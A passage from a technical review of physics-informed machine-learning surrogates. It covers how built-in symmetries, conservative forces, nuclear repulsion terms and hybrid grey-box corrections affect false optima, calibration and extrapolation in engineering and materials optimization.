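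Engineers can also teach a network a symmetry by training it on transformed copies of the data. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many copies this takes for machine-learned potentials, assuming that the energy changes noticeably when an atom moves by 0.1 Å (10⁻¹¹ m).

| Symmetry | Copies needed per structure |
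|---|---|
| Shifting all atoms of a crystal with a 10 Å cell | about 1,000,000 |
| Renumbering 30 neighbouring atoms | 30!, or about 3 × 10³² |
| Rotating the structure | about 20,000 |
| Inverting it through a point, as a mirror image | 2 |

Large datasets contain similar groups of atoms in many orientations, so 20,000 is achievable. This is why nearly all current potentials build in the first two symmetries, while several learn rotational symmetry from data.

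Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, measured how well 64 pretrained potentials obey such laws. They used 14 tests with exactly known answers, such as whether the energy stays the same when the structure is rotated. Each test converts the deviation d from the right answer into a score exp(−d/λ), where λ is a fixed scale, so a perfect score is 1. Nearly all the families with built-in rotational symmetry scored above 0.98 for rotation, while three families that learn the symmetry instead (PET, ORB and AllScAIP) scored close to zero.

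A score of zero can reflect a small symmetry error, because the scale for these errors is 10⁻³ and a deviation of 0.008 already gives a score that rounds to 0.000. A large PET potential, PET-OAM, did well in the crystal searches of Marcial and colleagues. In tests by Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, it identified stable crystals about as well as the best potential with rotational symmetry built in, with an F1 score (which counts both missed and false detections) of 0.924 against 0.925. Small violations of rotational symmetry evidently do not create many false optima.

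Several potentials build in rotational symmetry but not mirror symmetry, which makes them faster. In a crystal with mirror planes, some components of the shear stress must be exactly zero, but Hänseroth and Dreßler found that these potentials predict nonzero values. When an optimizer adjusts the shape of the crystal's cell along with the atoms, this false stress slowly tilts the cell away from its correct angles. The UMA potentials scored between 0.65 and 0.91 for rotation but only 0.13 to 0.18 for mirror symmetry. Averaging the stress over the structure and its mirror image removes the error but doubles the computation.

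Exact symmetry can also trap an optimizer at an unstable structure. Titanium is hexagonal at low temperature, and its body-centred cubic arrangement is unstable. Every atom in the cubic arrangement has perfectly symmetrical surroundings, so the forces on it cancel, and an optimizer that follows the forces of a symmetric potential never moves from there. With PET-OAM, tiny asymmetries in the potential pushed the structure away from this arrangement, and it settled in a stable one close to another cubic form. The forces also cancel there in the exact physics, so the search is at fault, not the surrogate. Nudging the atoms at random before the search would also fix the problem.

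The same asymmetry distorts structures that should keep their symmetry. When Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues relaxed about 257,000 crystals, 70% kept their original symmetry to within 0.01 Å and 88% to within 0.1 Å, so many of the distortions were slight.

### Forces that come from an energy

The force on each atom must equal −∂V/∂r, where V is the energy and r is the atom's position. Potentials that predict forces directly, such as EquiformerV2 in the crystal searches, can break this law, and no amount of training on rotated data can enforce it. Forces that obey the law are called conservative, and moving the atoms around any closed path then takes no net work because the energy is the same at the start and the end. A network can guarantee conservative forces by predicting V and differentiating it. Hamiltonian networks do much the same for moving machines, by learning an energy and deriving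 the motion from it.

Predicting forces directly is faster than deriving them from the energy gradient. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), a review, reports that the gradient method takes two to three times as much computation. Direct predictions also sometimes have lower errors on benchmarks, perhaps because the network is free to fit forces and energies separately.

Suppose an atom has the same minimum energy at every point on a ring of radius 1 Å, so the true force along the ring is zero. A network predicts the force with a small error of 0.01 electronvolts per ångström (eV/Å) that always points clockwise. An optimizer that follows the predicted forces, and stops only when they fall below 0.001 eV/Å, moves the atom clockwise forever. Each lap appears to release 2π × 0.01, or about 0.06 eV, although the atom returns to where it started. In a steep, bowl-shaped valley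 the same error would only shift the resting point slightly, so this problem arises mainly where the energy is nearly flat.

In *The dark side of the forces*, Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2025) used real potentials to measure the net work done when one molecule in liquid water is rotated, deformed and returned to its starting position. The net work was zero to within numerical precision for potentials that derive forces from an energy. Four potentials that predict forces directly gave 15, 132, −241 and −410 millielectronvolts, compared with a thermal energy of about 26 millielectronvolts at room temperature.

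They then counted how often an optimizer found a resting structure within 1,000 steps. They had trained both versions of two network designs, PET and SOAP-BPNN, on the same water data.

| Potential | Forces | Single water molecules relaxed | Liquid water relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PET | from energy | 83% | 58% |
| PET | direct | 75% | 52% |
| SOAP-BPNN | from energy | 91% | 59% |
| SOAP-BPNN | direct | 79% | 0% |
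| MACE | from energy | 94% | 83% |
| SevenNet | from energy | 81% | 88% |
| ORB | direct | 69% | 9% |

The two pairs differ because of accuracy. The direct PET version had an average force error of about 25 meV/Å, against 19 for the version with an energy, and relaxed liquid water almost as often. The direct SOAP-BPNN version had an error of 112 meV/Å, against 41, and failed every time. The true forces are conservative, so the circulating part of a model's forces can be no larger than its force error, and a more accurate model has a smaller circulating part. The tests also required forces of at most 10⁻⁴ eV/Å in liquid water, a limit so strict that even the conservative potentials often missed it.

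Larger tests give similar results. *MOFSimBench* (Kraß, Huang and Moosavi, 2025) relaxed 100 porous materials, mostly metal-organic frameworks, with up to 5,000 steps each and a force threshold of 10⁻³ eV/Å. The two potentials that predict forces directly failed to converge for 85% and 96% of the materials, because small oscillations kept the predicted forces above the threshold. Most of the potentials that derive forces from an energy converged nearly every time, and about half of their runs needed fewer than 500 steps.

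An unfinished relaxation does not always give a bad design, though. The potential that failed to relax 96% of the materials still gave more accurate cell volumes than the one that failed for 85%, which put 39% of the volumes within 10% of the DFT value. A newer version of that second potential, which computes forces as the gradient of an energy, put 89% within that range. It was also trained on different data, so the gradient may not explain all of the improvement.

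Hänseroth and Dreßler offer a cleaner comparison, because two of their ORB potentials share the same network and differ in how they produce forces. The score for agreement between force and energy along a stretched bond was 0.21 for the potential that predicts forces directly and 0.82 for the one that derives them from the energy.

Some evidence goes against conservative forces. *ADAPT* (2025) describes a potential that predicts forces and energies with separate networks. It relaxed structures better than a leading conservative potential. Conservative forces also do not guarantee that an optimization succeeds. In *A Benchmark for Quantum Chemistry Relaxations via Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025), SevenNet, which derives its forces from an energy, was trained on structures close to equilibrium. Its relaxations reached a loose threshold of 0.05 eV/Å in only 1.45% of cases and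 diverged in 18.51%.

It is harder to teach a network to conserve energy than to respect rotational symmetry, because the network can't learn energy conservation from transformed copies of a structure. The condition constrains how the force on one atom changes when another atom moves. For 30 atoms, it requires about 4,000 equalities, and checking them all during training takes too much computation. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti therefore recommend training a network on direct forces first and then fine-tuning its energy, which took about a third of the time needed to train a conservative potential from scratch. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues trained PET-OAM this way and also advise against relying on direct forces alone.

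Forces derived from a learned energy therefore rule out endless loops, but the energy can still have a false minimum. The forces then lead the optimizer smoothly to that minimum, and the relaxation converges.

### Atoms that come too close

Many false minima in learned potentials lie at short interatomic distances, where physicists know without any data that the energy must rise steeply because nuclei repel each other. *Nutmeg and SPICE* (Eastman, Pritchard and colleagues, 2024) explains why learned potentials often get this wrong. Atoms never overlap in realistic structures, so the training data contain no such case, and a network may well give it a very low energy. An optimizer that finds such a minimum reports a structure with overlapping atoms as highly stable.

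The remedy is a formula that Ziegler, Biersack and Littmark developed for fast ions hitting solids. For atoms with atomic numbers Z₁ and Z₂ at distance r, the energy is

E(r) = k·Z₁·Z₂/r · φ(r/a),

where k is 14.4 eV·Å. The first factor is the repulsion of two bare nuclei. The function φ falls from 1 towards 0 with distance, because the electrons between the nuclei increasingly screen them, and a is a length that depends on the two elements. A smooth switch turns the formula off before atoms reach normal bonding distances, where it is inaccurate and the network has data.

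Yan, Fan and Zhu (2025), in *Improving robustness and training efficiency of machine-learned potentials*, tested a potential with and without this repulsion formula on a ceramic that conducts lithium ions, a candidate for solid batteries. Without the formula, the potential still had false minima after 13 rounds of simulation and retraining, which ended with 802 training structures. When two lithium atoms came closer than 1.32 Å, their predicted energy fell instead of rising, with minima at about 0.7 and 0.15 Å. The repulsion formula gives about 400 electronvolts at 0.15 Å. In simulations above 900 kelvin, lithium ions clustered at nearly the distances of these minima.

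Adding data shrank the hole very slowly. Over the 13 rounds, the barrier in front of it rose from 1.31 to 2.05 electronvolts and its edge moved inward from 1.51 to 1.32 Å. Close pairs are so rare in simulations that each round added few of them. A second potential, trained on 2,024 structures, also had a hole, starting at 1.15 Å.

With the formula added, the energy kept rising as the atoms moved closer together. Yan and colleagues then trained new potentials with and without the formula in three rounds of increasingly hot simulations, and counted the structures in which atoms had clustered.

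| Round | Temperature | Clustered, with repulsion | Clustered, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100–400 K | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 500–800 K | 0% | 19.9% |
| 3 | 800–1,200 K | 0% | 57.9% |

A potential with the formula and only 25 training structures also reproduced how the ceramic changes crystal form and how fast its lithium ions move. To save computing, all these potentials learned from the predictions of the one trained on 2,024 structures rather than from DFT, which may have made the small training set look better than it would have with DFT data.

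These simulations follow the atoms' thermal motion, with no optimizer searching for low energies. A local search from a sensible structure might do better, because the barrier would stop it. A global search often starts from random positions, so some of its atoms would already be past the barrier. Hellyar, Salzbrenner and colleagues (2026) met this problem in a search of that kind in *Benchmarking empirical and machine-learned interatomic potentials using phase diagram predictions for Lead*. Their learned potential behaved badly at distances below 3 Å, so they had to exclude those distances from its starting structures.

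The repulsion formula does not need to be exact to keep an optimizer away from structures with atoms too close together. Yan and colleagues consider its parameters, and even its form, uncritical for this purpose, since any steep repulsion will do. Accuracy matters when the close encounters themselves are being studied. *Insights Into Radiation Damage in YBa₂Cu₃O₇₋δ From Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) refits the repulsion to quantum calculations to simulate collisions in a superconductor. The refitted curves differ from the standard formula mostly between 10 and 100 electronvolts, and repulsion fitted this way better predicts how deep ions penetrate.

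Engineers can also subtract the formula from the DFT energies before training, so that the network learns only the remainder. This is the parallel grey-box structure. *Nine-element machine-learned interatomic potentials for multiphase refractory alloys* (2026) does this for two potentials, and both stay smooth as the distance goes to zero. The learned part is negligible where the energies are high, so it cannot create a false minimum in the repulsive wall.

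When one of three atoms moves far away, the part of the energy that involves all three together must fade to zero, and a wall at short distances does not enforce this. In the tests by Hänseroth and Dreßler, only four of the potentials scored above 0.9 for this behaviour, and the median was 0.61. Potentials from the eSEN, UMA and AllScAIP families scored as low as 0.01 to 0.06, because a spurious interaction remained at distances where the real one has vanished.

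### False minima that break none of these laws

The remaining false minima lie at ordinary distances, and a 2025 study suggests that they are common. *Global properties of the energy landscape* (Cărare, Thiemann and colleagues, 2025) mapped the energy of six small molecules, including aspirin, paracetamol and ethanol. With DFT, the study found 28 minima and 67 transition states, which are the highest points on the lowest-energy paths between neighbouring minima. It then repeated the search with seven learned potentials and with GFN2-xTB, an approximate quantum method whose parameters are fitted to reference data.

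The search only rotated parts of a molecule around its bonds and then let the structure relax, so it should never break or form a bond. Cărare and colleagues called a minimum unphysical if the pattern of bonds had changed or a hydrogen atom had acquired several bonds. Every learned potential produced such minima. Some of the altered molecules might be real isomers, but GFN2-xTB produced no such minima from the same moves.

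The usual built-in laws did not prevent this. The potentials NequIP, MACE and Allegro have rotational symmetry built in and derive their forces from an energy. SO3LR also includes a formula for short-range repulsion. An aspirin molecule with a misplaced hydrogen atom violates none of these laws, because they don't describe how electrons form bonds. Among the methods tested, only GFN2-xTB contains equations for that.

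Cărare and colleagues then added training structures from the paths between the DFT minima, up to 500 per molecule. The three retrained potentials were far more accurate at the true minima and transition states, where their earlier errors had been about a hundred times larger than on ordinary test data. They also recovered more of the true minima. On one route between two shapes of salicylic acid, the predicted travel time at low temperature improved by a factor of 10,000 for Allegro and 1 million for MACE.

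Yet the retrained potentials had more unphysical minima than before. Cărare and colleagues suggest that the extra data made the energy surface rougher. A flexible network that has to pass through more points can develop more dips between them, and an optimizer visits these dips as readily as the true minima. The result also gives some reason to doubt that retraining alone will remove false optima. However, Cărare and colleagues added data only from the true paths, whereas an engineer who checks proposed designs would add corrected energies for the false minima themselves.

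GFN2-xTB's travel time for the salicylic acid route was off by a factor of about a thousand at low temperature, much worse than the retrained MACE's. Such methods also work best on small organic molecules like these six, so the absence of false minima may not carry over to metals or unusual compounds.

In the study of lead by Hellyar and colleagues, by contrast, a learned potential predicted a phase change more accurately than two older formulas that describe a metal atom as sitting in the electron cloud of its neighbours. In experiments, lead changes from a cubic to a hexagonal crystal at 13 to 14 gigapascals. The learned potential predicted the change at about 15. Both formulas predicted that the cubic crystal would stay stable up to about 60, even though the developers of one had reported the change at 13.3.

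An engineer looking for the most stable form of lead at 30 gigapascals would therefore get the wrong crystal from either formula. More searching would not help, because the wrong crystal is the formula's optimum. The learned potential found the right one, but it had a rougher energy surface as well as the limit on distances. Hellyar and colleagues needed a special minimizer to avoid getting stuck in local minima.

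## How strictly to impose incomplete physics

The two formulas for lead were too rigid to give the right crystal, while the learned potential was harder to search. Engineers face a similar trade-off when they build in physics they know is incomplete. Imposing the equations strictly can lock in an error that no amount of data will remove, but letting a learned part override them may bring back false optima.

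### The error that a wrong symmetry makes unavoidable

Suppose an engineer is cutting a bracket from a sheet of fibre-reinforced plastic and can choose the angle θ between the fibres and the load. Relative to its average over all angles, the sheet's strength is 1 + 0.3·cos 2θ, which is 1.3 along the fibres and 0.7 across them. The engineer's surrogate has a symmetry built in that would suit ordinary steel, so it predicts the same strength s in every direction. If the tests cover all angles evenly, its mean squared error is

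(s − 1)² + 0.045,

because 0.3·cos 2θ averages to zero and its square averages to 0.09/2. The best possible choice is s = 1, which leaves a mean squared error of 0.045, or a typical error of about 0.21. Neither more tests nor a larger network can reduce it.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, proved the general result. (Equivariance means that a model's output changes in step with its input, as a symmetry requires.) A symmetry groups inputs into sets that it treats as equivalent, such as all the angles of one sheet. A model that has to give one output for a whole set does best with the average of the true values, and the error that remains is their variance. The mean squared error is therefore at least

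Σ (share of the data in the set) × (variance of the true function within the set),

where the sum runs over all the sets.

The harm this does depends on what the optimizer can change. If it chooses only the sheet's thickness, the surrogate still ranks the options correctly, because a thicker sheet is stronger at every angle. If it chooses the angle, the surrogate predicts the same strength for every option, and the optimizer may settle on 90 degrees, where the bracket has little more than half the strength it would have at the best angle. A check would reveal the low strength, but retraining would not help, because the surrogate can only predict one strength for all angles.

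The bound also assumes that the model's inputs follow the same distribution as in training, but an optimizer changes that distribution. Suppose the engineer has tested only angles between 0 and 10 degrees. The strength hardly varies in that range, so the typical error on held-out tests is about 0.005. But the surrogate predicts 1.29 at every angle, including 90 degrees, where the true strength is 0.7. Wang and colleagues call a symmetry extrinsic where, as here, it maps the data to inputs that never occur in the data.

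Their robot experiments include both kinds of mismatch. In one experiment, a robot arm had either to stack a triangle on a cube or to push a red block left and a yellow one right. The stacking task looks the same in a mirror, but the pushing task does not. A network with mirror symmetry built in could succeed at a rate of at most 0.5 + 0.5c, where c is the share of stacking tasks. Its measured success rate followed this limit closely as c varied, while that of a network without the symmetry stayed roughly constant.

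In the other experiment, the two sides of the table were different shades of grey, so the mirror image of a scene never occurred. The theoretical minimum error was zero, yet the symmetric network sorted correctly in 71.5% of cases, compared with 99.5% for the network without the symmetry. The symmetric network had to learn to tell left from right by the shades. Both networks copied demonstrations, and no optimizer was run on them.

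### Model error that looks like noise

Bayesian optimization also needs an estimate of the surrogate's uncertainty, which has two sources. Measurement noise remains however many trials the engineer runs, but model uncertainty shrinks with more data, so the optimizer should choose trials that reduce model uncertainty.

A wrong symmetry can make model error look like noise. The direction-blind surrogate treats tests at 0 and 90 degrees as repeats of the same experiment, so it can only fit a difference between 1.3 and 0.7 as noise. More tests make its estimate of the average more certain, but its noise estimate stays at about 0.21. Its stated uncertainty would therefore not lead an optimizer to test the effect of angle.

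Berman, Ginesin and colleagues (2025) produced this effect in *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions*, using a network that predicts a vector at each point in space and the noise in that vector. The true vectors had no noise and followed a rule that the network's built-in symmetry did not allow. The network predicted vectors of almost zero length with very large noise. Its training objective, which rewards a match between errors and predicted noise, stayed fairly close to that of an unconstrained network, so an engineer watching only the objective might have missed the failure.

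Building a correct symmetry into a network did not reliably improve its uncertainty estimates. For ten properties of small molecules, where the true noise is zero, a network with the right symmetries predicted less noise than an ordinary network for four properties and more for six. In classifying galaxies, finer rotational symmetry raised accuracy, but the match between confidence and accuracy varied without a clear trend. These tests all used held-out data, so they do not measure how many extra trials a search would need if the symmetry were wrong.

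### Energy conservation in machines with friction

Conservation laws can be wrong for a particular machine in the same way. Suppose a pendulum loses 5% of its amplitude on every swing. After 20 swings it has 36% of its amplitude left, but a surrogate that conserves energy predicts the full amplitude. An optimizer using that surrogate to plan movements would let the pendulum coast when it needs a push.

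Hamiltonian networks have this law built in. They usually predict long motions better than neural ODEs, which learn how fast each quantity changes and use a solver to add up the changes. *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) separates the networks' built-in assumptions to find which one accounts for the advantage. It tests the models on simulated motions 20 times longer than those in training.

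Energy conservation did not explain this result. A Hamiltonian network conserves the energy it has learned, which can differ from the true energy. Training fits only the slopes of the learned energy, because the slopes determine the motion. Small errors in slope can add up to a large error in energy. Among models that predicted trajectories equally well, Hamiltonian networks conserved the true energy no better than neural ODEs.

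Gruver and colleagues then tested whether the geometric structure of the Hamiltonian equations helps. This structure keeps the volume of any group of nearby states constant as they move. They trained an ordinary neural ODE with a penalty for breaking it, but even with the best penalty weight, the improvement was negligible.

Most of the Hamiltonian networks' advantage came from a simpler assumption, that position changes at the rate given by velocity, so the network has to learn only the acceleration. A neural ODE with this assumption came close to the Hamiltonian networks on many systems. The Hamiltonian networks kept a lead on jointed pendulums described by angles, where the formula for the energy is much simpler than the one for the acceleration, but not on pendulums made of springs and described by ordinary coordinates. On two other systems, a magnetic pendulum and a rotor, a plain neural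 ODE did better than both.

The assumption about velocity holds with or without friction, which gave the neural ODE that learned only acceleration an advantage on systems that lose energy. Hamiltonian networks with no term for outside forces fitted damped pendulums poorly. An extended Hamiltonian network with such a term fitted them well, but the acceleration-only neural ODE nearly matched it with far fewer parameters. On simulated walking and hopping robots in MuJoCo, where motors add energy and feet hit the ground, Hamiltonian networks did worse than plain neural ODEs on every system and had difficulty fitting even the training data. The acceleration-only neural ODE did best.

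Dropping energy conservation therefore improved predictions, but Gruver and colleagues did not use the models to plan movements. A network that can predict any acceleration can also predict motion that gains energy without a source, which an optimizer could exploit. In the follow-up by Lutter and colleagues, one version of the learned friction was a compromise because it could only remove energy. This constraint is weaker than conservation, and it is true of friction.

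### How much freedom a correction can afford

A learned correction can also be too flexible for the available data. In the bracket example, let each strength test have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. An engineer fits a formula with k terms, starting with a constant, cos 2θ and sin 2θ, to n tests at evenly spaced angles. Noise in the tests then contributes an average squared error of k·0.09/n to the predictions. The direction-blind surrogate has k = 1 but also has its fixed error of 0.045. Setting the two totals equal gives

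n = 2(k − 1).

The three-term formula beats the blind surrogate once there are more than four tests. The 51-term formula can also represent the true curve, but it needs more than 100 tests to beat the surrogate. With 50 to 100 tests, it would do worse than a law the engineer knows to be wrong.

The crystallizer study, *Evaluating Extrapolation of Modular Hybrid Process Models for Pilot-Scale Batch Separation Processes*, compares corrections of different flexibility on real equipment. The crystallizer heats a solution of citric acid in water under vacuum until enough water has evaporated for crystals to form. Its mechanistic model has two main parts:

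- The evaporation rate is k·(p(T)·x − P), where p(T) is the vapour pressure of water at temperature T, x is the water fraction and P is the pressure in the tank.
- The heat input is U·(T_steam − T), where U is a constant and T_steam is the temperature of the steam.

The corrected models multiply these expressions by a learned factor that depends on T and x, either a linear formula or a small neural network. Another model replaces both expressions with neural networks. A further model keeps the equations but learns the vapour pressure curve and the steam temperature in them as polynomials.

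The researchers had data from only seven batches, in which operators had adjusted the steam and vacuum differently. They held out each batch in turn and chose the size and settings of the neural networks using only the other six. The table gives the combined error in temperature and mass, in units of 0.01, with the standard deviation over the seven held-out batches.

| Model | Error in training | Error on the held-out batch |
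|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | 2.77 | 3.32 ± 1.01 |
| Mechanistic, linear correction | 1.85 | 1.88 ± 0.61 |
| Mechanistic, neural correction | 1.79 | 2.27 ± 1.96 |
| Neural networks for both expressions | 1.20 | 2.91 ± 2.77 |
| Learned quantities inside the equations | 2.33 | 13.4 ± 2.49 |

The most flexible model fitted the training batches best but lost most of its advantage on new ones. The researchers think this is because the mechanistic model already describes most of the process and its error has a similar form in every batch, so a straight line is enough to correct it. Outside the training conditions, a neural correction can change form and counteract the equations. The polynomials did worst because they are inside a steep exponential relation that magnifies small errors. When the researchers used polynomials to learn only the heat input and kept the evaporation equation, the result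 was about as good as with the neural corrections.

Seven batches are too few to establish that linear corrections are better than neural ones, since the gap of 0.39 is small compared with the variation between batches. The linear correction's main advantage was that its results varied less. Using published values for citric acid solutions in the mechanistic model should have been more realistic, but it gave slightly worse results than using values for pure water. The linear correction reduced the typical error in predicting when crystals would appear only from 8.6 to 6.7 minutes. The study did not use an optimizer to choose operating conditions.

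### Corrections outside the training data

Two other studies from 2026 report that hybrids extrapolate better than models fitted to data alone, but not that they are better everywhere. Bourchas and Papalambrou (2026), in *Scientific Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning for Vessel Power Prediction*, predicted a ship's engine power from about 40,000 measurements taken over five months. The physical part of their model is the curve power = c·Vⁿ, where V is the ship's speed and c and n come from the shipbuilder's trials in calm water. A learned correction adds the effects of wind and loading.

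The hybrids were slightly less accurate on held-out measurements. With decision trees, the typical error was 208 kilowatts for the hybrid and 195 without the physical curve. With neural networks, it was 284 for the hybrid and 225 without the curve. Bourchas and Papalambrou split the data at random, so the held-out measurements came from the same conditions as the training data and did not test extrapolation.

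The hybrids' advantage appeared when Bourchas and Papalambrou plotted predicted power at speeds of up to 17 knots, including speeds with no data. The curve for the trees alone often flattened or fell at high speed, while the hybrid's kept rising. This matters for choosing a speed, because if power grows with the cube of speed, going from 14 to 17 knots takes 79% more power, and a surrogate with a flat curve predicts no increase. Decision trees give a constant output beyond the last training speed, so the hybrid's correction stayed fixed there and its predicted power rose with the physical curve. Bourchas and Papalambrou judged these curves by eye. They had no measurements at the highest speeds, did not test the physical curve alone, and ran no optimizer.

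*Structured Hybrid Mechanistic Models for Robust Estimation of Time-Dependent Intervention Outcomes* (Meir, Linial and colleagues, 2026) compared a physical model, a neural ODE and a hybrid model. In the first test, the true system was a simulated heavy cylinder swinging from one end, which the physical model treated as a point mass on a rod. The training data had a constant push of 10 to 12 units. Within this range, the hybrid and the neural ODE did about equally well. Both became less accurate for stronger pushes, but the hybrid less so. The physical model alone was worst.

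The second test did include a search, for the dose of the anaesthetic propofol that brings its concentration in the brain as close as possible to a target. The physical model came from a study of 24 healthy adults, and a later model based on about 1,000 people stood in for the truth. Patients' ages, weights and heights came from hospital records, while the drug concentrations were simulated. Each surrogate predicted the outcome of 6 or 11 doses, depending on the patient's age, and Meir and colleagues compared its choice with the best dose on the same list.

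The neural ODE gave the best doses for patients like those in the training data. The training data excluded patients over 60 or with a body mass index above 30, and for them the hybrid gave better doses than the neural ODE or the physical model. For patients with both characteristics, the neural ODE was the worst of the three. This is evidence that a hybrid can lead to better decisions outside the data, but the search had at most 11 options and aimed at a target, so it had little opportunity to exploit errors.

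Meir and colleagues also took care to keep the learned correction from replacing the physics. If the two are trained together, the correction can fit the data by itself and leave the equations unused. They therefore set the physical parameters first, froze them, and only then trained the correction. For the pendulum, a network trained on simulations of the point-mass model estimated the parameters from each recorded motion. They warn that these "effective" parameters give the correction a useful starting point but should not be read as estimates of the true ones.

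### Why a good fit does not identify the physics

The difficulty with such parameters is an old one in statistics. In 2001, Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed a way to fit a simulator to measurements while allowing for its errors, which *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) writes as

y(x) = η(x; θ) + δ(x) + ε(x).

Here y is the measurement at setting x, η is the simulator with physical parameters θ, δ is the discrepancy between simulator and reality, and ε is measurement error. This is a grey-box model in which δ, usually a Gaussian process, is the learned correction.

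The measurements constrain only the sum of the physical model η and the correction δ. In the earlier example, a reactor's true yield is 4u − u² at a catalyst load u, and the physical model is θu − 0.5u². A correction of (4 − θ)u − 0.5u² makes the sum equal the true yield for every value of θ. Suppose the engineer has data for loads up to 1.5, and the correction fades to zero well before a load of 3. The true yield at that load is 3, but the prediction is 3θ − 4.5, which depends on θ.

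| θ | Correction that fits the data exactly | Prediction at u = 3 without the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (physically correct) | −0.5u² | 7.5 |
| 3 | u − 0.5u² | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2u − 0.5u² | 1.5 |

All three grey-box models fit the data perfectly, so we cannot tell from the fit which θ is right. The physically correct value gives the worst prediction at u = 3, because the physical model then includes all the product the catalyst makes but only half of the loss. The vinyl acetate networks of Dake and colleagues had a related problem, since very different reaction rates produced nearly the same concentrations.

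Critics raised this objection in the published discussion of Kennedy and O'Hagan's paper, according to *Variational Calibration of Computer Models* (2018). More data may not resolve it because, according to *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026), an engineer's assumptions about the discrepancy can affect the estimated parameters however much data arrives. The same review notes that many researchers still consider the method a gold standard for prediction within the range of the data, where only the sum matters.

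Leaving out the correction does not solve the problem either. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (2026) reports a 2014 result by Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan that ignoring the discrepancy can make both the estimated parameters and the predictions biased and overconfident. In the yield example, more noisy measurements narrow the stated uncertainty around the least-squares estimate, θ = 2.5, although the catalyst's true value is 4.

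*Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) describes two remedies. An engineer can use expert knowledge to limit the plausible values of the parameters, for example from a separate experiment on the catalyst. Alternatively, a method that Plumlee published in 2017 requires the discrepancy to be orthogonal to the slope of the simulator with respect to its parameters, which stops the correction from doing work that a change in the parameters could do. In the yield example, that slope is u, so u·δ(u) must average to zero over the loads. For loads from 0 to 4, the condition gives

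4 − θ = 1.5,

so θ is again 2.5. The answer is now unique, but it is neither the physical value of 4 nor the value of 2 that puts the physical model's own peak in the right place.

### Choosing between a strict law, a penalty and a fading correction

A strict law is the best choice when it holds exactly for the equipment, and its advantage is greatest when data are scarce. Bradley and Cross (2026), in *Green Physics-Informed Machine Learning Models for Structural Health Monitoring*, measured the effect of strictness with Gaussian processes fitted to a repeating pattern. To reach a set accuracy, a model with no built-in period needed training data covering 80% of the range. A model given the period to within 10% needed 60%, and one with the period fixed at its true value needed 20%. For vibrations of a small metal aircraft structure, the three models needed 70%, 60% and 30%, or 80%, 60% and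 20% with denser data. These experiments tested prediction without an optimizer.

Bradley and Cross fixed the period only at its true value. If an engineer fixed it 10% too long, the predictions would be half a cycle out of phase after five and a half true periods, with peaks where the troughs should be. An optimizer minimizing vibration would then choose points where vibration is greatest.

When a law is inexact, an engineer can often replace it with a weaker one that holds exactly. The fibre-reinforced sheet does not have the same strength in every direction, but its strength stays the same when it is turned by 180 degrees, so a surrogate can enforce that symmetry and learn the rest. In a reactor with a leak or a side reaction, not all of the converted A ends up as B, so a network can predict the fraction that does, with a last step that keeps it between 0 and 1. Yields above 100% remain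 impossible, and the network can learn from data how much is lost.

A penalty suits a law that is nearly right over a range with plenty of data, but its weight matters. Suppose the engineer fits the bracket's strength with a + b·cos 2θ, adds a penalty λ·b² for depending on direction, and has precise tests at all angles. Minimizing the average squared error plus the penalty gives

b = 0.3/(1 + 2λ).

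For any finite λ, the predicted strength still peaks at θ = 0, so an optimizer that chooses only the angle finds the right one. The bias matters when aligning the fibres also wastes material. If the waste is equivalent to 0.15 units of strength, alignment is still worthwhile because the true gain over an average angle is 0.3. With λ = 1, however, the predicted gain is only 0.1, so the optimizer rejects the better design.

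More tests do not correct this, because both terms keep the same relative weight. An engineer has to reduce λ as the number of tests grows if the data are to override the law eventually. Bourchas and Papalambrou penalized some of their networks for departing from the cubic law of ship power, and fixed the penalty's weight at 100 for simplicity. The network with the penalty but without the sea-trial curve could still depart from the expected trend where data were sparse.

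If the correction fades away from the data, predictions there revert to the physical model. In the usual Gaussian process, the influence of a single measurement at distance d falls to exp(−d²/2ℓ²) of its full value, where ℓ is a length that the engineer sets or fits. In the yield example, with ℓ = 0.5 and data up to a load of 1.5, about 1% of the last measurement's influence remains at a load of 3. Fading makes sense if the physical model has the right trend outside the data, as the ship's power curve probably does. If the mismatch keeps the same form everywhere, it is better to extend the correction. The crystallizer's linear correction, which did not fade, extrapolated best.

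Fading is dangerous when the physical model omits a loss, as the reactor model with θ = 4 does, because the optimizer then moves toward a load of 4 again. With θ = 2, the surrogate returns to 2u − 0.5u² beyond the data, which is below the true yield at every load between 0 and 4, so the optimizer stays near the edge of the data, at a load of about 1.5, where the yield is 3.75. Repeatedly checking designs slightly beyond the edge extends the data and can lead the search to the optimum at a load of 2.

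An engineer can therefore have good reason to use a physically wrong parameter with a fading correction, provided the parameter makes the uncorrected model pessimistic. This requires knowing the direction of the model's error, though not its size. Like conservative training, this approach makes good designs far from the data look poor until they or nearby designs are tested.

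## Detecting exploitation from broken physical laws and validity limits

Checking designs just beyond the data takes high-fidelity runs, and an engineer who can run only a few should use them on the predictions most likely to be wrong. If the surrogate is not forced to obey a known physical law, violations of that law can help identify these predictions. For example, a black-box reactor model might predict a yield of 104%. The engineer can measure how far each prediction breaks the law and check the designs with the largest violations.

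To check the mass balance, the surrogate must predict more quantities than the optimizer needs. If a network predicts only the concentration of B, the engineer can spot an error only when the yield exceeds 100%. If it predicts A and B separately, their concentrations should add up to the initial concentration c₀ at any yield. When c₀ is 1 and the network predicts 0.3 of A and 0.6 of B, a tenth of the material is missing.

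### Patterned metal surfaces

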